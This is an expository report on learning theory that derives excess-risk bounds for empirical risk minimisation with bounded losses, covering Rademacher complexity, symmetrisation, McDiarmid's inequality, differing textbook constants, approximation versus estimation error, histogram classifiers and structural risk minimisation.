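# Excess-risk bounds for empirical risk minimisation with bounded losses: minimum risk, Rademacher complexity and confidence terms

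## The learning problem and the bound

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses a prediction rule from a collection fixed in advance by taking the one with the lowest average error on a sample of past cases. Least-squares regression does this, and neural network training approximates it. The central question is how well the chosen rule will do on cases outside the sample. The standard answer is an inequality with three terms on its right-hand side. It holds for every distribution of the data, provided that the cases are independent and the error on a single case cannot exceed a known limit.

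### The setting

An *example* is a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct answer. In spam filtering, x is an email and y is the label "spam" or "not spam". The learner receives a sample of n examples drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution. The theory assumes nothing more about the data. As Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) point out in *Deep learning*, y need not be a function of x, so two identical emails may have different labels.

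A *predictor* h turns inputs into answers. A *loss function* measures how bad each answer is with a number between 0 and B. In binary classification, where y takes only two values, the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so B = 1.

The *risk* L(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example, and the *empirical risk* L̂(h) is its average loss on the n sample points. Under the 0–1 loss, L(h) is the probability that h makes a mistake, and L̂(h) is the training error, the fraction of the sample that h gets wrong. The learner can compute L̂(h) but not L(h), which depends on the unknown distribution.

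The candidate predictors form the *hypothesis class* H, which the learner must fix before seeing the sample. An *empirical risk minimiser* ĥ is a predictor in H with the lowest empirical risk (if several tie, any of them will do). The *minimum risk* L* is the lowest risk that any predictor in H attains, and h* is a predictor that attains it. The *excess risk* of ERM is the difference L(ĥ) − L*, which is never negative. Definitions of excess risk vary. Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, also compares ĥ with the best predictor in H, whereas Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin compare it with the best predictor inside or outside H, so their excess risk also includes the gap between L* and that predictor's risk.

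Finding ĥ can be computationally hard. For linear classifiers under the 0–1 loss the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. The statistical theory mostly sets this difficulty aside. Bach (2020) notes in *Learning theory from first principles* that if the learner finds only a predictor whose empirical risk is within ε of the lowest, one adds ε to the bound.

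### Why the lowest training error is too low

For a single predictor chosen before the sample is drawn, the training error is an unbiased estimate of the true risk, and its typical deviation from that risk shrinks like 1/√n. These guarantees do not carry over to ĥ, the predictor ERM selects, because the same sample is used to select and evaluate it.

Suppose that the labels are fair coin flips, independent of the inputs, so every classifier has a risk of exactly 0.5. If 1,000 classifiers whose mistakes are independent of one another are evaluated on 100 examples, each one's training error has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the lowest will typically be around 0.34. The classifier with that error will still be wrong half the time on new examples. With 10,000 examples, the lowest training error will typically be about 0.484, which is much closer to the true risk but still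 too low.

The bias always runs in this direction, and a short argument shows why. On every sample, L̂(ĥ) ≤ L̂(h*), because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk in the class. Since h* does not depend on the sample, the average of L̂(h*) over all possible samples is L*. Writing E for that average,

E L̂(ĥ) ≤ L* ≤ E L(ĥ).

The selected candidate's training error is, on average, at or below the minimum risk, while its true risk is at or above it. The gap between its training error and true risk depends on how many genuinely different candidates there are. A single candidate involves no selection and therefore no bias, but with many candidates there is a substantial chance that at least one looks much better than it is, even though the chance is tiny for each one alone.

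### The statement

The bound needs one more object. Each predictor h in H gives rise to a function that maps an example to the loss of h on it, and the set of all these functions is the *loss class*. The central result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 2·Rad_n(loss class) + B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

The minimum risk L* is the risk of the best predictor in H. The *complexity term*, 2·Rad_n(loss class), measures how well the loss class can fit noise. Rad_n, the Rademacher complexity, is the expected maximum correlation between functions in the loss class and random signs on the n sample points. The *confidence term*, B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), is the allowance for an unlucky sample when the bound may fail with probability at most δ.

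The proof bounds the gap between risk and empirical risk for every predictor in H at once, so the bound applies to whichever one empirical risk minimisation selects.

Suppose H contains 1,000 classifiers, the best of which has a risk of L* = 0.10, and let n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The bound then limits the risk of the classifier that ERM picks to at most about 0.162. For a class this small, a more elementary method does slightly better. Bach's notes treat finite classes by adding up the candidates' failure probabilities, which gives about 0.146 with the sharpest constants. This sum is useless when H is infinite, as it is for linear classifiers or neural networks, but Rademacher complexity can still give a useful bound in those cases.

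Everything on the right-hand side is fixed before the sample is drawn, but the learner doesn't know all of it, because L* and Rad_n depend on the unknown distribution. For a finite class, Rad_n has an upper limit that holds for every distribution. L* has no comparable limit, and we got the figure of 0.162 by assuming that L* is 0.10. Without that assumption, the learner can still say that the risk of ĥ is within about 0.062 of the risk of the best classifier on the list.

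The phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" refers to the draw of the sample. A different sample could have produced a different ĥ with a different risk L(ĥ), so the left-hand side of the bound is random. If we repeatedly drew 10,000 fresh examples and ran ERM on them, then with δ = 0.05 the classifier's risk would be within the bound in at least 95% of repetitions in the long run. The remaining repetitions have unrepresentative samples, and the learner cannot tell from the bound whether theirs is one of them. The 95% describes repeated draws of the sample, not the share of predictions that are correct or the probability that this particular ĥ is good given the data.

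Guarantees of this type are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Van der Laan explains their advantages over the looser statement that excess risk shrinks at a certain rate. A rate leaves its constant unspecified and may apply only beyond some unstated sample size. A PAC bound holds at every n, and its dependence on δ is explicit. PAC bounds are also easy to combine. If a learner runs ERM on twenty separate problems and uses δ/20 in each, all twenty bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. This loosens each bound only slightly, because δ enters only through ln(1/δ).

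### Excess risk and the generalisation gap

Much of the literature bounds a different quantity, the *generalisation gap* L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ), which is the amount by which the training error understates the true risk. In practice, people estimate it by subtracting the training error from the error on a separate test set. It is easy to confuse with excess risk, but either can be near zero when the other is not. In the coin-flip contest with 100 examples, the winner has a gap of about 0.16 but an excess risk of zero, since no classifier in the class was any better. A learner that ignores the data and always returns the same poor classifier has a large excess risk, although its training error is an accurate estimate of its risk. For ERM, the expected excess risk is never more than the expected gap, because E L̂(ĥ) ≤ L*.

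Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved a bound of the gap type. Converted to the notation used here, and without an absolute value that the argument does not need, their result for classifiers is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2·Rad_n(loss class) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The complexity term is the same as before and the confidence term is half the size. More importantly, L̂(h) has replaced L*. The learner can compute L̂(ĥ) from the sample, so this inequality gives a numerical bound on the risk after training. If the best of the 1,000 classifiers made mistakes on 9% of the 10,000 examples, its risk would be at most about 0.14. That number is useful for deciding whether to use the classifier. Judging whether another member of H would have done much better requires the excess-risk bound, because a small gap between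 L̂(ĥ) and L(ĥ) is no evidence on that point.

A held-out test set is often the better tool for the first of these purposes. *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, by Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, considers setting aside part of the data for this. Because the held-out examples played no part in choosing ĥ, we can treat ĥ as fixed, and its average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its risk. But those examples are then unavailable for training, and the test set does not estimate L*.

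### Origins

The idea of controlling a whole class at once goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in Moscow, who had their results in draft by July 1966, announced them in a short note in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, regards the 1968 note as the true beginning of statistical learning theory. In the note's introduction, Vapnik and Chervonenkis already justified the mathematics by the needs of learning algorithms. This was less unusual then than it may seem now, because learning machines were a popular subject at Moscow's Institute of Automation and Remote Control during the sixties.

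Their starting point was Bernoulli's theorem, by which the relative frequency of an event in repeated trials approaches its probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, asked when this happens simultaneously for every event in a class. To see the connection with learning, take the event "h makes a mistake on this example". Its probability is the risk of h and its relative frequency is the training error. They proved that, once n is at least 2/ε², the probability of a discrepancy greater than ε anywhere in the class is at most

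4·m(2n)·e^(−ε²n/8),

where m(r) is the largest number of different subsets that the events can pick out from r points. They also showed that m(r) either equals 2^r for every r or grows no faster than a power of r. In the second case the exponential factor wins as n increases, so the bound goes to zero even when the class is infinite.

The constants in the 1971 inequality are loose. For the 1,000 classifiers with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it allows a discrepancy of about 0.095 between each classifier's empirical risk and its true risk. The empirical risk of ĥ may be too low by that much and that of h* too high, so the inequality guarantees only that the risk of ĥ is at most 0.29, whereas the three-term bound gives 0.162.

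Besides having loose constants, a bound that holds for all distributions has to allow for the worst of them. In *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* (2001), Koltchinskii argued that such a bound is often far too loose for the distribution at hand. He proposed measuring complexity on the sample itself, by attaching random signs to the losses and seeing how strongly some member of the class correlates with them. For classifiers, he showed that this amounts to running ERM on the same inputs with random labels. A class that can separate randomly labelled examples with few errors is too large. Koltchinskii, David Pollard, and Evarist Giné and Joel Zinn had brought random signs into the theory of empirical averages in the early 1980s as a proof device, but few people had used them to compute a complexity measure from data.

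Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, applied the expected value of this quantity, which they called the Rademacher complexity function, to classifiers built by combining simpler ones, such as neural networks and voting methods. For many of these classifiers, older combinatorial measures of complexity are very large or infinite. Bartlett and Mendelson gave a version for general bounded losses and showed how to bound the complexity of a composite class, such as decision trees of a given depth, using the complexity of its parts. Their theorems bound the risk of each predictor by its performance on the sample plus a penalty. Deriving a statement about L* from these bounds requires a comparison with h*.

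## How the bound is derived

The proof first bounds the excess risk above by a quantity that does not involve ĥ. It then shows that this quantity is rarely far above its average, and that the average is at most 2·Rad_n.

### Splitting the excess risk

Adding and subtracting the two training errors L̂(ĥ) and L̂(h*) turns the excess risk into a sum of three parts:

L(ĥ) − L* = [L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)] + [L̂(ĥ) − L̂(h*)] + [L̂(h*) − L*].

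The middle part cannot be positive, because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk in H. Dropping it leaves

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ [L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)] + [L̂(h*) − L*].

Suppose h* has a risk of 0.100 and a training error of 0.103, while ĥ has a risk of 0.115 and a training error of 0.098. The excess risk of ĥ is then 0.015, which is the sum of three parts: the risk of ĥ minus its training error (0.017), the training error of ĥ minus that of h* (−0.005), and the training error of h* minus its risk (0.003). The middle part is never positive because ERM minimises training error, so dropping it gives an upper bound on the excess risk, here 0.020. ĥ can therefore have a higher risk than h* only if the training error of ĥ is below its risk or that of h* is above its risk.

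This step involves no probability, since the inequality holds on every sample, and it is the only step that uses the fact that ĥ minimises the empirical risk. Van der Laan calls the inequality the "basic inequality" and starts every analysis of ERM from some version of it. If no predictor in H attains L*, the argument still works with a comparator whose risk is arbitrarily close to L*. Sutherland (2024), in *CPSC 532D — Statistical Learning Theory*, uses an arbitrary comparator in H from the start.

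### From one predictor to the whole class

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the second bracket. Since h* does not depend on the sample, L̂(h*) is an average of n independent losses with mean L*, so the probability that it exceeds L* by more than B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) is at most δ.

The gap L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ) cannot be treated in the same way because, as Sutherland points out, the losses of ĥ on the n sample points are not independent, since ĥ depends on every example. The law of large numbers guarantees a small gap for each fixed h in H once n is large enough, but the required n can vary with h, and in an infinite class there may be no n that is large enough for every h.

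In an extreme case, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, all labelled 1, and H contains every classifier that outputs 1 on some finite list of numbers and 0 everywhere else. Each classifier has a risk of 1, because a fresh number has probability zero of being on its list. A classifier fixed before the sample is drawn also has a training error of 1, which equals its risk. But for every sample, H contains a classifier whose list is exactly the sample points, and its training error is 0. The largest gap between risk and training error in H is therefore 1 at every sample size.

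The proof gets around the problem by allowing for the worst gap in the class,

G = sup_h [L(h) − L̂(h)],

where sup, the supremum, is the maximum over all h in H if there is one, and otherwise the smallest number that no h exceeds. Because ĥ belongs to H, its own gap is at most G, however the learner chose it. The excess risk now satisfies

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ G + [L̂(h*) − L*],

and ĥ no longer appears on the right.

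This step requires H to be fixed in advance. A learner who picked H after looking at the data would need a supremum over every class they might have picked. The step also doesn't use the fact that ĥ is more likely to be one of the better predictors in H than one of the worst. Bartlett and colleagues call the replacement "crude", but add that in many problems nothing can improve on it by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions.

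### Concentration around the mean

The right-hand side of the last inequality, denoted Φ, is a random number that depends on the n examples. The next step shows that Φ is unlikely to be much larger than its mean.

Hoeffding's inequality covers only averages, and a supremum of averages is not an average. McDiarmid's inequality covers any function f of n independent examples that is not too sensitive to any one of them. Suppose that replacing the i-th example, while keeping the others, never changes f by more than c_i. Then, for every t > 0,

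P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/C), where C = c_1² + … + c_n².

Sutherland proves this by revealing the examples one at a time. Before the first example, the best forecast of f is E f, and after the last one it is f itself. The k-th example shifts the forecast by an amount X that has mean zero, given the earlier examples, and stays within an interval of length c_k. By a result known as Hoeffding's lemma, E e^(λX) ≤ e^(λ²c_k²/8) for any such shift and any λ. Combining the n shifts gives

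E e^(λ(f − E f)) ≤ e^(λ²C/8).

By Markov's inequality, the probability that f − E f is at least t is then at most e^(−λt + λ²C/8) for every positive λ. Setting λ = 4t/C minimises this bound and gives e^(−2t²/C).

Applying the inequality to Φ requires a bound on how much Φ can change when one example is replaced. The risks L(h) and L* stay the same because they do not depend on the sample. Each L̂(h) is an average of n losses between 0 and B, so it changes by at most B/n. Each predictor's gap between L(h) and L̂(h) therefore changes by at most B/n, and so does the supremum G of these gaps. The other part of Φ, L̂(h*) − L*, also changes by at most B/n, so Φ changes by at most 2B/n.

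With every c_i equal to 2B/n, C is 4B²/n. Setting exp(−2t²/C) equal to δ and solving for t gives t = B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), which is the confidence term. The mean of Φ is simply E G, because L̂(h*) has mean L*. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ E G + B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

Treating the two parts of Φ together gives a smaller confidence term. Sutherland instead bounds them separately, applying McDiarmid's inequality to G and Hoeffding's to h*, each with failure probability δ/2, so ln(2/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). With B = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this raises the confidence term from 0.0245 to 0.0272.

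The step that applies McDiarmid's inequality requires independent examples, and it is the only step that requires a bounded loss. An unbounded loss must therefore be bounded first. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) contains an example. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers that people have ranked. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the amount by which the preferred answer outscores the other. The loss grows without limit as u becomes more negative. If the scores must lie between −5 and 5, u cannot fall below −10, so the loss cannot exceed about 10. The proof then holds with B ≈ 10, and the confidence term is about ten times as large as for the 0–1 loss.

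McDiarmid's inequality uses only the largest change that one example could cause, even if changes that large are rare. Inequalities that take the variance into account can give tighter bounds.

### Symmetrisation

The remaining term is E G, the average worst gap. It is hard to handle directly because it contains L(h), which depends on the unknown distribution. Symmetrisation replaces E G with an upper bound that involves only losses on sample points and coin flips.

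It begins with a second sample of n examples, z′_1, …, z′_n, drawn from the same distribution and independent of the first, z_1, …, z_n. Nobody collects this *ghost sample*, which exists only in the proof. Write ℓ_h(z) for the loss of h on the example z, and L̂′(h) for the average loss of h on the ghost sample. Since L(h) is the mean of L̂′(h),

E G = E sup_h E′[L̂′(h) − L̂(h)] ≤ E sup_h [L̂′(h) − L̂(h)],

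where E′ averages over the ghost sample only and the last E averages over both samples. The inequality holds because the supremum on the right may pick a different h for each ghost sample, while the one on the left must settle on one h for all of them. The right-hand side has a natural reading of its own: it measures how much better some member of H can look on a training set than on a test set of the same size.

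Hajek and Raginsky (2019), in *ECE 543*, explain why it is reasonable to compare two samples instead of comparing one sample with the true risk. If L̂(h) is close to L(h) for every h, then so is L̂′(h), and the two are close to each other. The converse is also plausible, because two independent averages seldom agree unless both are close to a fixed value.

The random signs come next. The difference between the two averages is

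L̂′(h) − L̂(h) = (1/n) Σ [ℓ_h(z′_i) − ℓ_h(z_i)],

with the sum running from i = 1 to n. Swapping z_3 and z′_3 reverses the sign of the third term and leaves the others alone. The swapped pair of samples was exactly as likely as the original pair, so the expected supremum stays the same. This is true for any set of swaps, and therefore also if a coin flip decides each one. Let σ_1, …, σ_n be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. Then

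E sup_h [L̂′(h) − L̂(h)] = E sup_h (1/n) Σ σ_i [ℓ_h(z′_i) − ℓ_h(z_i)].

Finally, separate the two samples. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the right-hand side is at most

E sup_h (1/n) Σ σ_i ℓ_h(z′_i) + E sup_h (1/n) Σ (−σ_i) ℓ_h(z_i).

The signs −σ_i have the same distribution as σ_i, and the ghost sample has the same distribution as the real one. Both terms are therefore equal to Rad_n(loss class), and

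E G ≤ 2·Rad_n(loss class).

The factor 2 is there because each of the two samples contributes one Rademacher complexity. Putting this into the inequality from the previous step completes the proof:

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 2·Rad_n(loss class) + B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

Bounding the expected excess risk does not require McDiarmid's inequality. Taking expectations in L(ĥ) − L* ≤ Φ gives E L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 2·Rad_n(loss class), with no confidence term.

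How loose the symmetrisation bound is depends on the class. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and the class contains only two classifiers, "always 0" and "always 1". With n = 100, E G is about 0.040. Introducing the ghost sample raises this to 0.056, and separating the suprema raises it to 0.080, so in this example the bound would hold without the factor 2. For the class of finite lists, the bound is exact, because G is always 1 and Rad_n is ½. Rad_n has this value because, for any pattern of signs, some classifier has a loss of 1 wherever the sign is +1 and 0 wherever it is −1. This example shows that no constant smaller than 2 would work for every class.

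Bartlett and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected largest absolute gap. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and Rad_n is defined with an absolute value around the sum, this expectation is at least ½·Rad_n − √(ln 2/(2n)). Rademacher complexity therefore gives the right order of magnitude for the gap, except when both are as small as 1/√n.

Symmetrisation requires independent examples, because swapping one pair must not change how that example relates to the rest of the sample. It also requires a fixed class, since otherwise a swap could change H. The examples need not share a distribution. A lemma in *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) allows a different distribution for each example and draws each ghost example from its partner's distribution. The lemma bounds the gap between L̂(h) and the average of the n examples'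 expected losses. The common distribution matters because it makes that average equal to L(h), the risk on a fresh example.

The expectation in Rad_n is over both the sample and the signs, because E G is an average over samples. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the usual methods for calculating the complexity work on one fixed sample. Their results carry over to Rad_n when they hold for every sample. A learner can also use the complexity computed on the observed sample, but the bound is then slightly looser, as in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), to allow for the chance that the sample is unusual.

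If H is uncountable, G might not have a well-defined expectation. *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) rules this out with an explicit assumption, but many textbooks don't address the problem.

### Why many textbooks have a factor of 4

Readers who look the bound up will often find 4·Rad_n where the derivation above gives 2·Rad_n. The usual route goes through the two-sided uniform deviation,

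D = sup_h |L(h) − L̂(h)|,

which counts gaps in either direction. Both brackets left over from the three-part split are at most D, so L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 2D. Hajek and Raginsky obtain the same inequality from a general fact about minimisation: if two functions never differ by more than ε, then a minimiser of one comes within 2ε of the minimum of the other. Symmetrisation gives E D ≤ 2·Rad_n, this time with an absolute value in the definition of Rad_n, and McDiarmid's inequality takes care of the fluctuations. For losses between 0 and 1, the result is

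L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 4·Rad_n(loss class) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

The extra 2·Rad_n comes from replacing the bracket L̂(h*) − L* with D. The bracket has mean zero because h* is fixed independently of the data, whereas D may have a mean as large as 2·Rad_n because it allows for a predictor chosen using the data. The replacement does not change the confidence term, because changing one example moves 2D by at most 2/n, the same bound as for Φ.

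The two-sided route is still common in research papers. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026), for instance, uses the three-part split and then bounds the excess risk by twice the two-sided deviation. The course notes *Chapter 7 Rademacher complexity* avoid the absolute value but reach the same factor of 4. They use one supremum for predictors whose empirical risk is below their true risk and another for those whose empirical risk is above it, each allotted half of δ.

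The table compares the results for losses between 0 and 1. The last column is for the 1,000 classifiers with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Every row uses Rad_n = 0.0186, its upper limit for a class of this size.

| Route | Complexity term | Confidence term | Limit on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid's inequality for G and h* together | 2·Rad_n | √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.062 |
| G and h* separately (Sutherland) | 2·Rad_n | √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) | 0.064 |
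| Twice the two-sided deviation (Hajek and Raginsky) | 4·Rad_n | √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.099 |
| Two one-sided suprema (*Chapter 7 Rademacher complexity*) | 4·Rad_n | √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) | 0.102 |

For a numerical guarantee, 0.062 is clearly better than 0.099, but the difference doesn't matter for rates. The two-sided version also has the advantage that a bound on D limits how far every training error in the class can be from the true risk, in both directions.

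The third row makes the two-sided version look slightly better than it is, because the absolute value can only make Rad_n larger. Taking the absolute value has the same effect as adding the negative of every function to the class. Without the absolute value, a single predictor has zero complexity because the random signs average out, and zero is the right value when there is nothing to select. With it, a single predictor whose loss is always 1 has a complexity of about 0.008 at n = 10,000.

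### Bartlett and Mendelson's constants

Bartlett and Mendelson define Rademacher complexity with an absolute value and with 2/n in front of the sum instead of 1/n. Their version, R_BM, is at least 2·Rad_n, and equals 2·Rad_n when the class contains the negative of each of its functions.

The second part of their Theorem 5 is the bound on the generalisation gap given earlier in converted form. For classifiers with outputs +1 and −1, the original inequality is

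L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + ½·R_BM(H) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The coefficient ½ looks four times better than the 2 in the bound derived above, but the two complexity terms are essentially the same. R_BM already contains one factor of 2. The other comes from measuring the complexity of H itself, where the derivation above uses the loss class. The 0–1 loss of h on (x, y) is (1 − y·h(x))/2. The constant ½ drops out of the Rademacher complexity because the signs have mean zero, and multiplying a random sign by the label y leaves it a random sign. The loss class therefore has half the complexity of H, and

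2·Rad_n(loss class) = Rad_n(H) ≤ ½·R_BM(H).

The same cancellation simplifies a proof in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks* (2026), where the factor ½ in the loss cancels the 2 from symmetrisation.

The confidence term is half as large as in the excess-risk bound because Bartlett and Mendelson apply McDiarmid's inequality to G alone, which changes by at most 1/n when one example is replaced.

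Their more general Theorem 8 covers any loss between 0 and 1 and lets the learner measure performance on the sample with a different cost φ, also between 0 and 1, as long as φ is never smaller than the loss. The complexity term is R_BM of a class of shifted costs, each equal to φ at the prediction minus φ at a prediction of 0. If φ is the loss itself, this term is again at least 2·Rad_n(loss class), because subtracting one fixed function from every member of a class does not change Rad_n. The confidence term is √(8 ln(2/δ)/n), which is 0.054 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, compared with 0.012 in Theorem 5.

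Most of that increase comes from the subtraction. The shifted costs can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so changing one example can change their supremum by as much as 2/n, and the subtracted function needs its own deviation bound, which uses half of δ. The subtraction is there because the rule that Bartlett and Mendelson use to bound the complexity of the costs in terms of that of the predictors requires every cost to be zero when the prediction is zero. The corresponding rule for Rad_n without the absolute value does not require this, so a proof that uses the one-sided definition can omit the subtraction.

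## Minimum risk and approximation error

The bound compares ĥ with the best predictor in H, so it guarantees low risk only if L* is low. L* is easy to confuse with two other minima. The *Bayes risk* is the lowest risk that any predictor can attain, in H or not. The *minimal empirical risk*, L̂(ĥ), is the lowest training error in H. The Bayes risk depends only on the data distribution, L* depends on the distribution and on H, and L̂(ĥ) changes from sample to sample.

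In binary classification, let η(x) be the probability that an example with input x has label 1. The best prediction at x is the more likely label, which is wrong with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The Bayes risk is the average of this probability over all inputs, and it is zero if the input determines the label.

All three minima differ in the following example. The inputs are the four corners of a square, each equally likely. The correct label is 1 at two diagonally opposite corners and 0 at the other two, but noise flips each label with probability 0.1. H contains the linear classifiers, which predict 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other.

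- The Bayes risk is 0.10, because a predictor that knows the pattern is wrong only when noise flips the label.
- L* is 0.30. No straight line separates the two diagonals, so every linear classifier predicts the less likely label at one corner or more. The best ones do so at exactly one, and their risk is ¾ × 0.1 + ¼ × 0.9.
- The minimal empirical risk averages about 0.25 on samples of 100, because ERM gives up whichever corner costs it the fewest training errors.

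### Approximation and estimation

Adding and subtracting L* splits the distance between the risk of ĥ and the Bayes risk into two parts:

L(ĥ) − Bayes risk = [L* − Bayes risk] + [L(ĥ) − L*].

The first bracket is the *approximation error*, the error due to restricting attention to H. The second is the *estimation error*, which this report calls the excess risk. The three-term bound controls only the estimation error. Bousquet points out in *Statistical Learning Theory* that this is also the only random part, since the approximation error does not depend on the sample.

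In the corner example, ERM on 100 examples almost always picks a classifier that gets exactly one corner wrong, which has zero excess risk. Its risk is still 0.30, three times the Bayes risk, and more data will not reduce it. Linear classifiers can label the four corners in only 14 ways, so the bound for finite classes applies. With δ = 0.05, it limits the risk to 0.348 at n = 10,000 and to 0.305 at n = 1,000,000, approaching the class's minimum risk of 0.30 rather than the Bayes risk.

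Enlarging H cannot raise L*, and some classes are rich enough to bring the approximation error to zero for every distribution. Bach notes that saying anything useful about how quickly this error falls as the class grows requires assumptions about the function to be learned, whereas the bound on the estimation error requires none.

Terminology varies. Rosasco, in *Learning bounds for ERM*, calls L* minus the Bayes risk the "irreducible error", because nothing can reduce it once H is fixed. He uses "approximation error" for the extra risk from adding a regularisation penalty to the empirical risk.

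### The trade-off in histogram classifiers

A histogram classifier on [0, 1] divides the interval into k equal cells and predicts the more common training label in each cell. It minimises empirical risk over the 2^k classifiers that are constant on every cell, because a majority vote minimises the number of training errors in each cell.

For this class, the best correlation with random signs in a cell with m examples averages half the expected absolute value of a sum of m random signs, which is at most ½√m. Summing over the k cells gives at most ½√(kn), and dividing by n gives Rad_n ≤ ½√(k/n). The expected estimation error is therefore at most √(k/n).

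The approximation error depends on how smooth η is. In *Plug-in Classification Rules and Histogram Classifiers*, Nowak (2007) proves that if a classifier estimates η by some function g and predicts 1 wherever g is at least ½, its risk exceeds the Bayes risk by at most 2E|η(x) − g(x)|. A wrong choice at x adds |2η(x) − 1| to the risk there, and the classifier makes one only if ½ lies between η(x) and g(x), so the added risk is at most 2|η(x) − g(x)|. Let g be the average of η over each cell. If η changes by at most ½ per unit of x, it stays within 1/(2k) of its average over a cell, so the approximation error is at most 1/k. If η is steeper, the constant changes but the bound is still of order 1/k.

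With n = 1,000,000, the two limits are as follows.

| Cells, k | Approximation error, 1/k | Estimation error, √(k/n) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The two limits are equal when k = n^(1/3), which is 100 here. Their sum is smallest at k = 159, but its value there, 0.019, is close to its value at k = 100, so k need not be exactly optimal. When the limits are equal, both errors shrink like n^(−1/3), so halving them takes eight times as much data.

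Nowak also shows that the risk of a histogram classifier converges to the Bayes risk for every distribution, provided that k and n/k both grow without limit. Smoothness gives the convergence a rate, which gets much worse as the input dimension grows. Csáji, Györfi and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−1/(p+2)) for bounded inputs in *On Rate-Optimal Partitioning Classification from Observable and from Privatised Data* (2023), where p is the dimension of the subspace that contains the continuous part of the inputs. For p = 10 and a million examples, that is about 0.32 before constants, which is a very weak guarantee.

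The 1/k bound on the approximation error can also be loose. A cell contributes to this error only if η crosses ½ inside it, since otherwise a single label is right for the whole cell. If η crosses ½ only once and the inputs are spread evenly, one cell contributes, and the error is of order 1/k². An error as large as 1/k requires η to fluctuate around ½ over much of the interval. Csáji and colleagues quantify this with a *margin condition*, which requires the probability that η(x) lies within t of ½, but does not equal it, to be at most a constant times t^γ. The approximation error is then of order k^(−(1+γ)).

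In one of their examples, η increases linearly through ½, so γ = 1. The best k is still of order n^(1/3), but the total error falls to order n^(−2/3), or about 0.0001 at n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants. The estimation error shrinks as well, because the majority vote is seldom wrong in cells where η is far from ½. The three-term bound does not use this and still gives 0.01.

### Structural risk minimisation

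The best number of cells, k, depends on η, which the learner doesn't know. Choosing the k with the lowest training error would not work, because splitting cells never raises the training error. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's *structural risk minimisation* adds a penalty for complexity to the training error.

The learner fixes a sequence of classes H_1, H_2, …, each containing the one before. For histograms, H_1 can have one cell, H_2 two, H_3 four, and so on, doubling each time. Let ĥ_j be the empirical risk minimiser in H_j, and let L*_j be the minimum risk there, attained by h*_j. The learner computes ĥ_j for every class and keeps the one with the lowest value of L̂(ĥ_j) + pen(j), where

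pen(j) = [upper limit on 2·Rad_n for the loss class of H_j] + B·√(ln(j(j+1)/δ)/(2n)).

This penalty is Bartlett and Mendelson's bound on the generalisation gap, with failure probability δ/(j(j+1)) for the class H_j. These probabilities add up to at most δ, even if there are infinitely many classes. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h in every class H_j satisfies L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + pen(j).

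Call the selected predictor h̃ and its class H_s. For any other class H_j,

L(h̃) ≤ L̂(h̃) + pen(s) ≤ L̂(ĥ_j) + pen(j) ≤ L̂(h*_j) + pen(j).

The first inequality is the gap bound. The second holds because the learner chose the lowest penalised value, and the third because ĥ_j has the lowest training error in H_j. It remains to replace L̂(h*_j) with L*_j. Only one class matters here, the one that minimises L*_j + pen(j), and the sample plays no part in determining which class that is. A single use of Hoeffding's inequality is therefore enough. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

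L(h̃) ≤ min_j [L*_j + pen(j)] + B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Subtracting the Bayes risk from both sides turns L*_j into the approximation error of H_j, so the method finds the best available compromise between approximation error and penalty without knowing η. Results of this kind are called *oracle inequalities* because, as Koltchinskii (2006) explains in *Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization*, the learner does nearly as well as it would with the help of an oracle who knows the right class.

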